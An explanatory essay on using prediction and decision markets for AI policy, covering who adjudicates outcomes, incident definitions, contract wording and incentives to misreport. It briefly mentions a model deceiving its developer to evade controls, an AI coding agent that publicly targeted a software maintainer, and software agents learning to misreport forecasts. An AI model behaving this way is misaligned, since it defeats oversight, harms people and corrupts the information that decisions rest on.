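# Who Resolves the Bet When Markets Make AI Governance Decisions

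## How a decision market works and where it needs a judge

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payout depends on a future event. The simplest contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys one for 70 cents gains 30 cents or loses 70, so the purchase is a good deal only if the chance of the event is above 70%. Traders buy when they think the price is too low and sell when they think it is too high, so observers commonly read the price as the traders' joint estimate of the probability. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily trading on platforms such as Kalshi, a company-run exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, at times exceeds $1 billion.

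Before anyone gets paid, a person or system, called the adjudicator, has to rule on what happened. That ruling is the resolution. People rarely think about this step when the bet is on who won a football match, but it gets harder when the event is vaguely defined and a government has used the market's price to make law.

Governments could use prices to guide decisions through conditional contracts, which are bets that count only if somebody chooses a stated option and are refunded otherwise. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, gives the example of a bet that the Democrats would win the 2008 US presidential election, void unless Hillary Clinton became their nominee. A price of 60 cents would mean that traders gave the party a 60% chance of winning with Clinton. If the same bet were offered for each of her rivals, the party could see which nominee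 traders thought most likely to win. A set of markets like this, one for each option, is a decision market if its prices guide or determine the choice.

Hanson would use such markets to choose national policy. In his proposal, which he named futarchy, citizens vote on what outcome to pursue and markets choose the policies. Elected representatives write a formal definition of national welfare, which might start from GDP and add things like lifespan or leisure. Traders then bet on what welfare will be with a proposed policy and without it. If the prices clearly favour the policy, it becomes law at once. As an example of a clear result, Hanson suggests that the gap between the two prices be at least twice the bid-ask spread (the distance between the best offers to buy and to sell) in either market, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. In case today's definition of welfare contains a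 mistake, a further market can veto the proposal by predicting lower welfare under the definition that will be in force a year later.

None of this works unless somebody measures welfare afterwards. Hanson gives that job to agencies overseen by the elected side of government, which must keep publishing figures under every old definition that still has unsettled bets. To limit corruption, he suggests that several agencies collect similar data and that the median of their estimates be the official one. He adds that a great deal already depends on GDP, and that most rich countries keep corruption in measuring it to a tolerable level. His point holds for GDP, which has decades of method behind it, but AI policy has no comparable statistic. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, drafted the most widely used definition of an AI incident, yet as recently as 2024 it described "AI incident" as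 an emerging term, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*.

### A licence for large training runs

Suppose a government is considering a rule requiring a licence to train AI models above a certain size. It opens two markets in the same contract, which pays $1 if the official record shows fewer than 50 serious AI incidents in the two years after the decision. Trades in the licence market stand only if the government adopts the rule, and those in the no-licence market only if it doesn't. The contract sells for $0.65 in the licence market and $0.55 in the no-licence market, so traders see a 65% chance of staying under 50 incidents with the rule and a 55% chance without it. The government has promised to follow the prices, so it adopts the rule, and everyone who traded in the no-licence market gets a refund.

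Suppose a trader pays $65 for 100 licence contracts. If the government adopts the licence and the adjudicator finds 49 incidents or fewer, she collects $100, a profit of $35. If the adjudicator finds 50 or more, she loses her $65. If the government never adopts the licence, she gets her $65 back, however many incidents there are. Whoever took the other side of her trade put up $35, so $100 is held until the ruling. The total value of all such unresolved bets is the market's open interest.

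It is the refund that makes the price conditional. The trader can ignore every future in which there is no licence, because those futures cost her nothing. Hanson gets to the same result by division. Say traders think adoption is 80% likely, and adoption together with a low count 52% likely. Then a claim that pays $1 for adoption with a low count is worth 0.52 ÷ 0.80 = 0.65 of a claim that pays $1 for adoption alone. (Refunds also create some false incentives, which are a separate problem.)

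### Four rulings

The government has made its choice, but nobody can pay the trader until someone rules on whether it really adopted the licence, what counts as a serious incident, and how many there were. If she disagrees with the ruling, someone also has to hear her appeal.

Whether a policy has been adopted can be disputed. Parliament might pass the licensing law, for example, but ministers might then set the size limit so high that no company needs a licence, or the start date might be delayed by eighteen months. If the law still counts as adopted, the licence bets stand and the no-licence traders get their money back. If it doesn't, the reverse happens. Hanson saw this difficulty. He would treat each policy proposal like a contract, which can name its own rules of interpretation or its own arbitrator, and leave the remaining gaps to the courts.

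The meaning of "serious" depends on which law's definition the contract uses. Sidhu and colleagues explain that under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident is one that leads directly or indirectly to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on developers of the most advanced models, instead uses the term "critical safety incident". This includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk, even when nobody gets hurt. It excludes much of the ordinary harm that the European definition would cover. Choosing a statute also doesn't fully settle what counts as serious. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident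 response* (2026) points out that "serious harm to a person's health" presupposes a measurable threshold of seriousness, which developers don't have.

Counting incidents also requires judgment. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from volunteers, held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's automated news monitor held 9,218. The totals differ partly because the two use different sources and partly because they separate one incident from the next differently. The OECD monitor groups news stories in a rolling four-day window, so a story that resurfaces a month later can be counted as a second incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found 12 matching entries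 for 2025. Three of these were composite stories covering many people, and the 12 entries together described between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. A contract with a limit of 50 incidents would need a judge to decide whether to count entries or harms.

Somebody can write a rule for when two records count as the same incident, but the rule will favour one side of the bet. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that pools several incident databases, tells the language model that sorts its records to keep them separate when unsure, because a missed merge only leaves a duplicate while a wrong merge erases an incident. That is sensible for research, but in the licensing market it would raise the incident count and pay whoever bet against the licence contract.

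The contract also has to name a source, since different sources can give different answers to the same question. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, describe two nearly identical bets on the highest temperature in New York. Kalshi settles its bet from a weather station in Central Park and Polymarket from one at LaGuardia Airport, and the two stations frequently record different temperatures. Bets about AI can have the same problem. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a study of betting by language models, excluded a market on the ranking of AI models because the plausible leaderboards can disagree on a given day, so the outcome depended on which one the operator chose.

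Official sources on serious AI incidents are hard to find. Companies in the EU report to different authorities depending on the type of system, and Mengesha and colleagues found no mandate for anyone to consolidate or publish the reports. California's Office of Emergency Services is due to give the legislature its first annual report on critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's listing for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The National Law Review reports that the public summaries will be anonymised. A trader who suspects that two entries describe the same event may therefore be unable to check.

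Gebele and Matthes list the rules on disputes, appeals and invalid markets among the things that make similarly worded contracts different bets. For example, traders are really betting on what the official who keeps the incident register will record, unless a court can overturn the register on appeal, in which case they are betting on how the court will rule.

### Two borderline incidents

Suppose that at the end of the two years the register shows 48 undisputed incidents and two doubtful ones. Let the doubtful ones be two of the ten real cases that *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* used to test a scheme for deciding which incidents deserve an international response. In one, an AI coding agent researched and then publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code. In the other, security researchers got into an exposed database belonging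 to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The paper grades both cases "alert", rather than "escalate" or "discard", and acknowledges that other assessors might have judged its cases differently.

If the adjudicator leaves out either case, the count is at most 49 and every licence contract pays $1. If both are included, the count is 50 and the contracts pay nothing. The trader gains $35 in the first outcome and loses $65 in the second. With a million contracts outstanding, the adjudicator's ruling decides which side gets $1 million, even though the underlying events are the same either way.

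The cut-off causes some of this problem. In *An Introduction to Futarchy* (2014), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes a contract without one. A government is deciding whether to bail out the banks, and tokens pay $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP ten years later. The bailout token trades at $24.94 and the no-bailout token at $26.20, so the government lets the banks fail, reverses the bailout trades and pays holders of the no-bailout token according to GDP a decade later. A 1% error in measuring GDP would produce a 1% error in the payment. The licensing contract could similarly pay, say, one cent for each incident by which the total falls short of 100, and the two doubtful cases would then move the payment from 52 cents to 50. The adjudicator would still have to make all four rulings, but each doubtful case would affect the payment much less.

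Hanson's median also protects less than one might hope when the contract has a cut-off. Suppose three agencies count 46, 49 and 51 incidents. The median is 49, which is below the cut-off, so the contract pays. Anyone who can get the lowest agency to report 60 instead raises the median to 51, which is above the cut-off, and the contract no longer pays.

### Why a ruling two years later affects the choice today

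The government adopted the licence two years before anyone ruled on the incidents. A bad ruling can unfairly cost traders money, but it can't change the earlier decision to adopt the licence.

Traders know they are buying a claim on the adjudicator's answer, so the price reflects the answer they expect. Hanson makes a similar point about unclear proposals, saying that traders would have to average over the likely interpretations. Suppose that on a narrow reading of "serious", the chance of staying under 50 is 75% with the licence and 65% without it, and on a broad reading 45% and 35%. If traders think the narrow reading is twice as likely as the broad one, the licence contract is worth ⅔ × 0.75 + ⅓ × 0.45 = $0.65, and the no-licence contract is worth $0.55. So the prices in the example could come from traders who are quite unsure how the adjudicator will read the contract. The decision would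 still be right, because the doubt lowers both prices equally.

The market goes wrong when traders expect a different reading depending on the choice. A licence would probably come with a duty to report incidents, so the office would receive and record more of them. Mengesha and colleagues warn that raw incident counts mix up how often harm happens with how much people use AI and how readily they report what goes wrong. Suppose traders expect a broad count with the licence and a narrow one without it. The prices become $0.45 with the licence and $0.65 without it, and the market rejects a licence that would have improved the odds by ten points on either reading. This can happen without bribery and before the adjudicator starts work.

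Hanson accepts that traders would approve a policy that raised measured welfare without raising real welfare, so he would bar markets from approving policies that substantially change how the agencies measure welfare. The rule is reasonable, but a strict court might use it to reject almost any useful AI licence, since a large part of a licence's purpose is to find out what goes wrong.

Traders already have to bet on how a contract will be interpreted as well as on what will happen. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes a contract on Iran with a deadline of 30 April 2026. Traders broadly agreed that the rescue operation for an American F-15E did not meet the contract's criterion, and the price fell almost to zero. The contract then resolved Yes. The traders who lost had followed the public facts but guessed wrong about how the criterion would be interpreted.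 A government that took the low price as a forecast of events in Iran would have made the same mistake.

### Who could rule

An official source, such as a statistics office or a regulator's register, can settle a contract by publishing a figure. In blockchain systems, a mechanism called an oracle reports the outcome to the contract, and it can be fully automatic when the answer is a number in a data feed. Liu and colleagues point out that such feeds can't handle contracts that require interpretation, which rules them out for most of the licensing example. The company running the market can decide the outcome itself, as Kalshi does when it interprets and applies its own rules. A panel of experts or arbitrators can also hear the evidence and vote.

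Polymarket settles disputed bets by a vote of token holders, run through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands unless someone else challenges it. If it is challenged, holders of UMA's digital token vote. Each vote is weighted by the number of tokens the holder has staked, which they can lose for voting wrongly. Liu and colleagues object that this system defines the correct answer as whichever one wins the vote, so there is no independent check if someone gains control of the vote.

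The newest candidate for judge is a language model that reads the contract and the evidence and gives a ruling. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, describes a version in which an AI agent gathers the evidence itself and reports whether the market can be resolved.

A single market can also divide the judging. The licensing contract could take its count from a regulator's register, have a panel decide borderline cases, and send disputes about adoption to a court. Liu and colleagues favour a similar division, in which a staked vote handles routine challenges and anyone who posts a bond can call on a more trusted reviewer above it.

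## Policy proposals and contract texts: can AI outcomes be written so that they can be judged?

Hardly anyone has proposed letting market prices decide AI policy. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a different kind of market, in which governments license private regulators and AI companies have to buy oversight from one of them, with no betting on outcomes.

A 2023 workshop came closer. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, brought together about 20 forecasters and specialists for two days to estimate the effects of various AI policies. For example, they estimated a 51% or 68% chance, depending on hardware policy, that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. On average, only five or six people answered each question.

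The organisers defined a "moderate catastrophe" as an event that led at least one head of state, cabinet member or similarly senior official from a permanent member of the UN Security Council to voice concern in public. An adjudicator could check that quickly. But the definition depends on what officials say, so a small accident could count as a catastrophe if one minister expressed concern about it. AI contracts often have this problem, because wording that is easy to rule on tends to miss what people care about.

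The blogger Scott Alexander thinks decision markets are the best hope for prediction markets to change society, but he suspects that the big platforms don't ask the right questions. In *Mantic Monday* (2026), a column on his site Astral Codex Ten, he lists some that matter, such as whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. He notes that some of his questions are long-term, some are conditional and some are hard to resolve. The chip question is arguably all three.

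### A forecast that triggers a pause

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, by the economist Jason Abaluck (2026), proposes tying AI policy to forecasts. A government agency, or a body working for it, would run several AI forecasting systems, called evaluators, with read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. Each evaluator would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the laboratory carries on as planned. If the chance passed a threshold, the laboratory would have to pause frontier development while people audited it. It could restart once the forecast risk of restarting had fallen for a fixed period.

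Other proposals would have regulators act when a model demonstrates a dangerous capability. Abaluck worries that this may be too late, because the dangerous advance may already have occurred in an ability nobody was measuring.

Abaluck's plan is a forecast trigger and not a market, since nobody buys or sells anything, but he wants to combine it with markets. The evaluators would use public market prices as one of their inputs, and laboratories could run internal markets by giving employees money they had to trade with. Abaluck finds that the best language models still forecast less well than people with proven records, so he would add such people to supplement the evaluators until the models catch up.

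This plan needs an adjudicator even though the pause depends only on the forecast, because someone has to find out whether the forecasts are any good, and that means ruling on what happened. Abaluck accepts this, and says that each forecast must be as precise as a contract on Polymarket or Kalshi. But if a high forecast stops a model's release, nobody learns whether the release would have led to disaster, so the only forecasts that get tested are those low enough to let the release go ahead.

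### The GPT-7 contract, clause by clause

Abaluck's sample contract about a hypothetical OpenAI model, GPT-7, specifies a condition, an outcome, a deadline, a geographical scope and a causal link.

The condition is that OpenAI opens GPT-7 to outside developers before 1 June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. Anyone can check whether developers have access. The safeguards are harder to judge because Abaluck gives only examples: training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests, screening the customers who make them, and setting tiers of access. It would be unclear whether the condition was met if OpenAI introduced two of the three, or all three in a form that users bypassed within a week. An auditor with access to the company's systems could rule on this. OpenAI knows more than any auditor, but it has the most to gain from saying that the safeguards were in place.

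The outcome is an AI-assisted biological incident that kills at least 1 million people, anywhere in the world. Health ministries and the World Health Organization would be the natural sources for the death toll. A threshold this high should cause fewer disputes than a limit of 50 incidents, because most attacks would fall well short of it. The contract still needs to specify whether to count confirmed deaths or excess deaths (those above what a normal year would bring), which differed by millions for Covid-19.

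The deadline is 1 June 2029. Suppose someone releases a pathogen in April 2029 that kills 400,000 people by June and 2 million by the autumn. It is unclear whether the deadline applies to the attack or to the millionth death, but one more sentence in the contract would settle this.

The causal link is much harder to repair. Access to GPT-7 has to be a "but-for or substantial contributing factor". A but-for factor is one without which the deaths would not have happened. Suppose the attackers used GPT-7 to fix a failing laboratory procedure, and a rival model would have given them the same help. The attack would have happened anyway, so GPT-7 was not a but-for factor, but it may have been a substantial one. Either is enough, so the adjudicator would have to decide what "substantial" means.

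She would also need evidence. The attackers may be dead or unknown, and OpenAI would hold the chat logs. Abaluck's proposal to make AI laboratories keep auditable records and to punish wilful concealment would help. A criminal court could weigh the evidence, but probably not by the time traders expected their money. Covid-19 is a discouraging precedent, because a contract that depended on the cause of the pandemic would have gone years without a ruling. Alexander reports that a market on whether the virus leaked from a laboratory peaked at about 85% in 2023, hovered around 50% for a long time, and had fallen to 27% by January 2026.

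The best way to judge the outcome is probably a standing panel of investigators with the legal power to obtain a laboratory's records, and a rule for what the contract pays if they can't reach a finding. The panel would have to be set up before the disaster.

### Leaving out the word "caused"

The economists Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh would avoid causal clauses altogether. In *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* (2026), an essay on the site Empiricrafting, they give the example of betting on whether AI will have caused sales of Cheerios to double by 2030. Nobody can observe how many Cheerios people would have bought without AI, so nobody can settle the bet. They have no such objection to a bet on whether the US Bureau of Labor Statistics will report employment in some occupation below a stated number, which an adjudicator can settle by reading the bureau's published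 figure.

They propose markets on employment and wages in different occupations one, two and five years ahead. The bureau already publishes yearly estimates for about 830 occupations. They also want markets on what AI can do, such as its score on the ARC-AGI-3 reasoning test or whether it can pass Steve Wozniak's coffee test by making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. AI laboratories, large technology companies and philanthropists would pay for the markets, mainly by rewarding traders who post offers close to the going price, so that others have someone to trade with. They say it is an open question how much money this would take.

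Their markets would inform students, companies and governments rather than make decisions for them, but their standards for a good contract also apply to decision markets. The data must be checkable and come from a publisher that will keep measuring the same thing in the same way. The quantity must be too large for a trader to move, and enough people must care about it to trade.

The requirement for steady data rules out anything that depends on one company's voluntary disclosure. Private sources can also refuse to take part. Roberts (2026) reports in *Kalshi hits pause on flight cancellation contracts* that Kalshi called off its planned contracts on flight cancellations in July 2026, and that the flight-tracking company FlightAware barred Kalshi from using its data to settle bets.

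Some of the economists' suggestions do badly by these standards. A single organisation runs ARC-AGI-3, and the economists hope that the AI laboratories whose models take the test will sponsor the markets.

The essay says little about who would rule in a dispute. Fradkin and Ezra Karger, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, give more detail in a funding request on Manifund, a site where donors support projects. They ask for $250,000 for a four-month pilot and estimate that the full plan would cost roughly $10 million. They would draft contracts with a fallback data source, rules for revisions and cancellations, and worked examples of settlement. They would also arrange independent review of settlements, and might bar employees of leading AI companies from trading. They list money, regulation, low participation and poor forecasts as ways the project could fail, but not disputed rulings.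 That omission is reasonable for contracts on employment statistics, but less so for those on AI capabilities.

Employment contracts can't show how much of a change AI caused, as Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh acknowledge. A decision market can recover some of this by comparing prices. Suppose we delete the causal clause from the GPT-7 contract and pay on any biological incident that kills a million people, natural or not. One market covers release with the safeguards and the other covers release without them. Say a natural pandemic of that size has a 2% chance either way, and leaving out the safeguards adds half a percentage point. The contracts are then worth 2 cents and 2.5 cents. Nobody has to trace an attack to GPT-7, because the half-cent gap is the traders' estimate of the extra risk. (This assumes that the choice to release the model carries no other news about the risk.)

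The drawback is that the gap is tiny. Under Hanson's suggested rule, it would have to be at least twice the bid-ask spread, so the spread could be no wider than a quarter of a cent. That would be hard to achieve in a market on such an unlikely event. The causal clause gives traders a cleaner question but makes the contract much harder to adjudicate.

### Did Anthropic pause?

People can already bet on AI policy, and contracts about a single government order are the easiest to write. On 12 June 2026, the US government told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its model Claude Fable 5. Polymarket (2026) then offered a bet on when the government would lift the order. An official announcement by the president, the government or Anthropic would count if it made clear that the government no longer required the company to block all non-US nationals. Polymarket's *Claude Fable 5 restored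 for US customers by…?* (2026) has more detailed rules. A version that excludes some customers by nationality counts as restored, but a placeholder on Anthropic's website doesn't.

Whole categories of policy are harder to define. For a contract on whether the US would enact an AI safety bill in 2025, Polymarket counted laws that barred AI from certain uses, such as dealing with customers. A ban on customer service chatbots could therefore have counted as a safety law, which would have surprised many people who work on AI safety.

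The wording of Kalshi's contract on an AI research pause is open to more than one reading. According to Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* terms, it pays $1 if xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons. The current version covers the period before 1 January 2027. By February 2026 traders had exchanged about $27,000 on it, according to the copy of the market page in Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*. One user complained there that companies routinely pause development over safety concerns. If that is true, the contract, read literally, should already have paid out. But Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* lists the chance at 13%, so traders evidently expected a narrower reading.

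On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and no particular incident had prompted the decision. He also wrote in the essay that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable".

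A trader who had bet on a pause could argue that Anthropic stopped work on a model for safety reasons, and that the contract covers any model. A trader on the other side could reply that a company can't pause training it hasn't begun, and that Amodei rejected the word "pause". The first argument seems stronger, because Amodei was rejecting a halt to AI development in general, while the contract requires a pause on only one model, but it isn't strong enough to make the ruling certain. As far as public reports show, the question was still open in early December.

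The choice of source makes this worse. Kalshi's public summary names only The New York Times as the source that verifies the outcome, while the full terms also list the four AI companies. If the newspaper is decisive, an editor's choice of verb could change the payout by a dollar a contract, and journalists did describe the event differently. ABC News reported in its headline that Anthropic was delaying training. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in the general release of new models, which is a different activity from training. On the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026) used the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* for a post containing a passage in which Amodei wrote "delayed".

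Other platforms have worded the question differently. Metaculus had a version about large training runs, which the play-money site Manifold copied as *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. It expired at the end of 2025, but its wording is still useful for comparison. Manifold also has a broader question, *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*.

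| Question | What has to happen | Would Anthropic's delay count? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | A named company pauses work on any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons | Probably, unless only work already under way can pause |
| Metaculus | A named company says it is pausing every training run above some size, and cites safety | Doubtful, since Amodei announced a delay to one model |
| Manifold | A very large company announces a pause or real limit, mainly for safety, and takes a concrete step such as delaying a product | Almost certainly |

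The Metaculus and Manifold questions depend on an announcement, which an adjudicator can read but which may not be true. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Nobody outside the company can easily tell. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" to AI companies, and evaluators with that access could judge whether a pause was real.

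A contract should also specify which date counts. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) recorded that price on 10 October. In late November, Amodei said the company had "recently" decided to delay training that would otherwise have begun that month. If Anthropic made the decision in October, traders could argue over whether a pause starts with the decision, the missed start date or the announcement.

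### Choosing what to measure

A government designing its own decision market would have to choose an outcome metric, and the usual candidates have different weaknesses.

Incident counts are closest to what an AI regulator cares about, but they are also the least stable, because the total depends on reporting habits and on the rule for separating one incident from another. It is clearer what counts as one death. But counting deaths due to AI requires the kind of causal ruling that makes the GPT-7 contract so difficult, and the effect of an AI policy would be hard to see in a count of all deaths.

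Economic output has the best official record, and no trader could move it much, but it would be a poor sole measure of a safety policy. Suppose a licence costs the economy 0.2% of GDP and removes a 1-in-500 chance of a disaster that would halve GDP. The licence gains 0.1% on average and costs 0.2%, so policymakers who followed a market that pays on GDP would reject it. Many people would accept that cost to avoid such a disaster, but the outcome metric would have to include their aversion to disaster.

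Benchmark scores are quick and precise, but an adjudicator may still have to decide which test setup counts. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, it reported that humans could solve every environment in the test and that the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that ARC Prize verified the perfect score.

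Suppose a contract pays $1 if an AI model "solves ARC-AGI-3" by the end of 2026. It pays if any verified run counts, but GPT-6.2 Astra's result isn't enough if "solves" means 100% on the standard setup. A contract on whether GPT-6.2 Astra would reach 70% on the standard setup would pay, by 0.3 points. Naming ARC Prize as the source doesn't settle which score counts, because both scores are from its test, so the contract also has to name the setup.

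The setup also affects which company is ahead. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 79% on the standard setup. A bet on the best standard score would favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but a bet on the best score with any setup would favour OpenAI. Polymarket usually uses a public ranking called LMArena to settle its bets on which AI is best. Alexander says this ranking usually, but not always, matches common sense.

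A company can influence its own benchmark score far more than any trader can influence national employment. It can adapt the setup, train for the test or delay a model until after the deadline. None of this has to be dishonest, but a government that tied a rule to the score would let the companies it regulates influence the result.

Better drafting would prevent some of these disputes. Alexander is interested in having language models write the rules, since they can list pages of edge cases that would bore a person. A model drafting an ARC-AGI-3 contract might well have distinguished standard from adapted setups. More detailed rules would help less with the GPT-7 contract, because the adjudicator might understand the wording perfectly and still be unable to find out what the attackers would have done without the model.

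### Bets that nobody can collect

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2035. A buyer who pays 5 cents loses her money if humanity survives and can't spend the dollar if it doesn't, so the contract is worth nothing to her, however likely she thinks extinction is. The seller keeps the 5 cents in every future where money has any use. The price should therefore fall close to zero whatever the risk, and a government that read it as a probability would conclude that the risk was negligible.

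A better adjudicator can't solve this, because the price would be wrong even if everyone trusted the ruling. Abaluck says that a risk of extinction above 10% within the next year would require immediate action, but an ordinary market could never produce such a figure. His evaluators could, since their forecasts don't depend on a payout. But if extinction happened, nobody would be left to check those forecasts, and surviving the year wouldn't prove that a 10% estimate was too high.

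Smaller disasters can distort prices too. Traders could still be paid after an attack that killed a million people, but they might doubt in advance that the exchange would stay open or that anyone would finish the investigation.

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh point out that traders in long contracts want at least the interest they could safely earn elsewhere. If the platform pays no interest on the money it holds, this can leave wrong prices uncorrected when outcomes are decades away. At a safe interest rate of 4% a year, a dollar in five years is worth about 82 cents today. A trader who sees a 60% chance of some event would then pay up to 0.60 × 0.82 = 49 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it happens. She would pay up to 0.40 × 0.82 = 33 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't, so she would bet against the event only if its price were above 67 cents. She has no reason to trade when the price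 is between 49 and 67 cents. For a 20-year contract the range is 27 to 82 cents, which is too wide to guide any decision.

A platform could narrow the range by paying interest on deposits. It would be harder to guarantee that a contract written now will still make sense in 2046. The office that publishes the data may have closed, and the companies named in the contract may have merged or disappeared. Benchmarks become outdated even faster. ARC-AGI-3 was nearly impossible for AI, and eight months later an AI got a perfect score on it.

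### Can earlier events stand in?

The usual reply is to bet on things that happen sooner. Abaluck would test his evaluators on model release dates, the benchmark results of unreleased models, security incidents short of disaster, and signs that models can copy themselves. He also suggests measuring how well a model with a fixed budget can persuade people to do something costly, such as buying a product.

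His most concrete example concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview made training a small neural network about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled human. A laboratory could repeat the exercise with each new model, and an adjudicator could read the result within weeks. Settling a bet from a later forecast would also shorten the wait, but someone may then try to influence that forecast.

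Bets on earlier events would test whether forecasters know what is going on inside the laboratories, but they would be a much weaker test of whether the same forecasters can judge the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose one evaluator puts the yearly risk of some disaster at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. The chance of ten years without the disaster is 99% if the first is right and 90% if the second is right, so a decade without it would give us almost no reason to prefer either estimate. The evaluators' records on release dates wouldn't settle which estimate is better, because predicting when a company will launch a product is a different skill.

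Abaluck argues against waiting for demonstrated capabilities because they can be poor proxies for danger, or can appear only after a dangerous change in something nobody measured. The same objection applies to many of his own proxies, including benchmark scores and speed-ups.

Even a perfect market in the earlier event would not estimate how likely that event is to lead to disaster, which the government also needs to know. Suppose traders see a 40% chance that some model will speed up AI training a hundredfold by next June, and the adjudicator can measure the speed-up exactly. If such a model would bring a 1% chance of disaster, the risk by this route is 0.4%, but if it would bring a 10% chance, the risk is 4%. A government might reasonably accept the lower risk and order a pause at the higher one, but the market on speed-ups doesn't show which figure is right. Someone has to estimate the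 chance of disaster using their own judgment, and that person will have more say over the pause than the traders do.

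## Theory: what refunds and market-made choices do to the bets

Even a perfect adjudicator can rule only on the policy the government adopts. If it adopts the licence, nobody finds out how many incidents there would have been without one, so bets in the no-licence market are refunded and those forecasts are never tested. A trader can therefore make money only in the market for the adopted policy, and her trades help decide which policy is adopted.

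### Paid to make the worse option win

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that if the decision maker always picks the option with the best price, no way of scoring forecasts gives every trader a reason to be honest. As *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) summarises the result, even a neutral trader who knows all the facts may gain by getting a worse option chosen.

The problem is easiest to see in a market design of Hanson's in which each trader replaces the current forecast with her own and the operator later pays her for any improvement in accuracy. With a quadratic score, a forecast of p carries a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't, and the trader receives the old forecast's penalty minus her own. If the true chance is q, moving the forecast from r to p earns her (r − q)² − (p − q)² on average. That is highest when p = q, so someone who trades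 only once in an ordinary prediction market does best by being honest.

In the two licence markets, the licence price starts at 0.60 and the no-licence price at 0.40. One trader knows that the true chances of staying under 50 incidents are 0.65 with the licence and 0.55 without it. If she corrects both prices, the government adopts the licence, and she earns 0.05² = 0.0025 for correcting the licence price and nothing for correcting the other. If she leaves the licence price alone and pushes the no-licence price to 0.61, the government rejects the licence and she earns 0.15² − 0.06² = 0.0189. At $1 million per point of score, she makes $18,900 by misleading the government, compared with $2,500 by correcting both prices.

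She can earn more by lying in the market that the operator will cancel. She lowers the licence price to 0.54 and moves the no-licence price to its correct level of 0.55. The government then rejects the licence, so she earns the full 0.15² = 0.0225 and loses nothing on her false forecast about the licence.

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives an even odder case. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If she reports this, the company builds wind and she earns nothing, because she didn't improve the wind forecast. So she reports that wind has no chance. The company then builds solar, which she expects to fail, and pays her for predicting the failure.

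These examples assume that no better-informed trader comes along afterwards. If one does, and the licence price stands at a false 0.54, the newcomer can earn 0.11² = 0.0121 by correcting it to 0.65. The government then adopts the licence after all, and the original trader loses 0.0096. Falsely pushing the no-licence price to 0.61 is safer, because the newcomer would earn only 0.0025 by correcting both prices, but 0.0036 by correcting the no-licence price and marking the licence down to 0.54. Competition between informed traders helps, but the government's choice may still depend on who trades last.

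Traders can misreport without setting out to. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes software agents that learned from their payments how to report forecasts. When the decision maker always chose the option that looked best, a lone agent learned either to report accurately or to selectively report low forecasts, depending on its starting settings.

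Traders don't always have an incentive to lie. They had one in the licence example because the no-licence price was wrong by 15 points and the licence price by only 5, so most of the profit was in the market for the worse option. If the errors had been the other way round, the honest trade would have paid best. But the government can't tell which case it is in without already knowing the true chances.

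### Leaving part of the choice to chance

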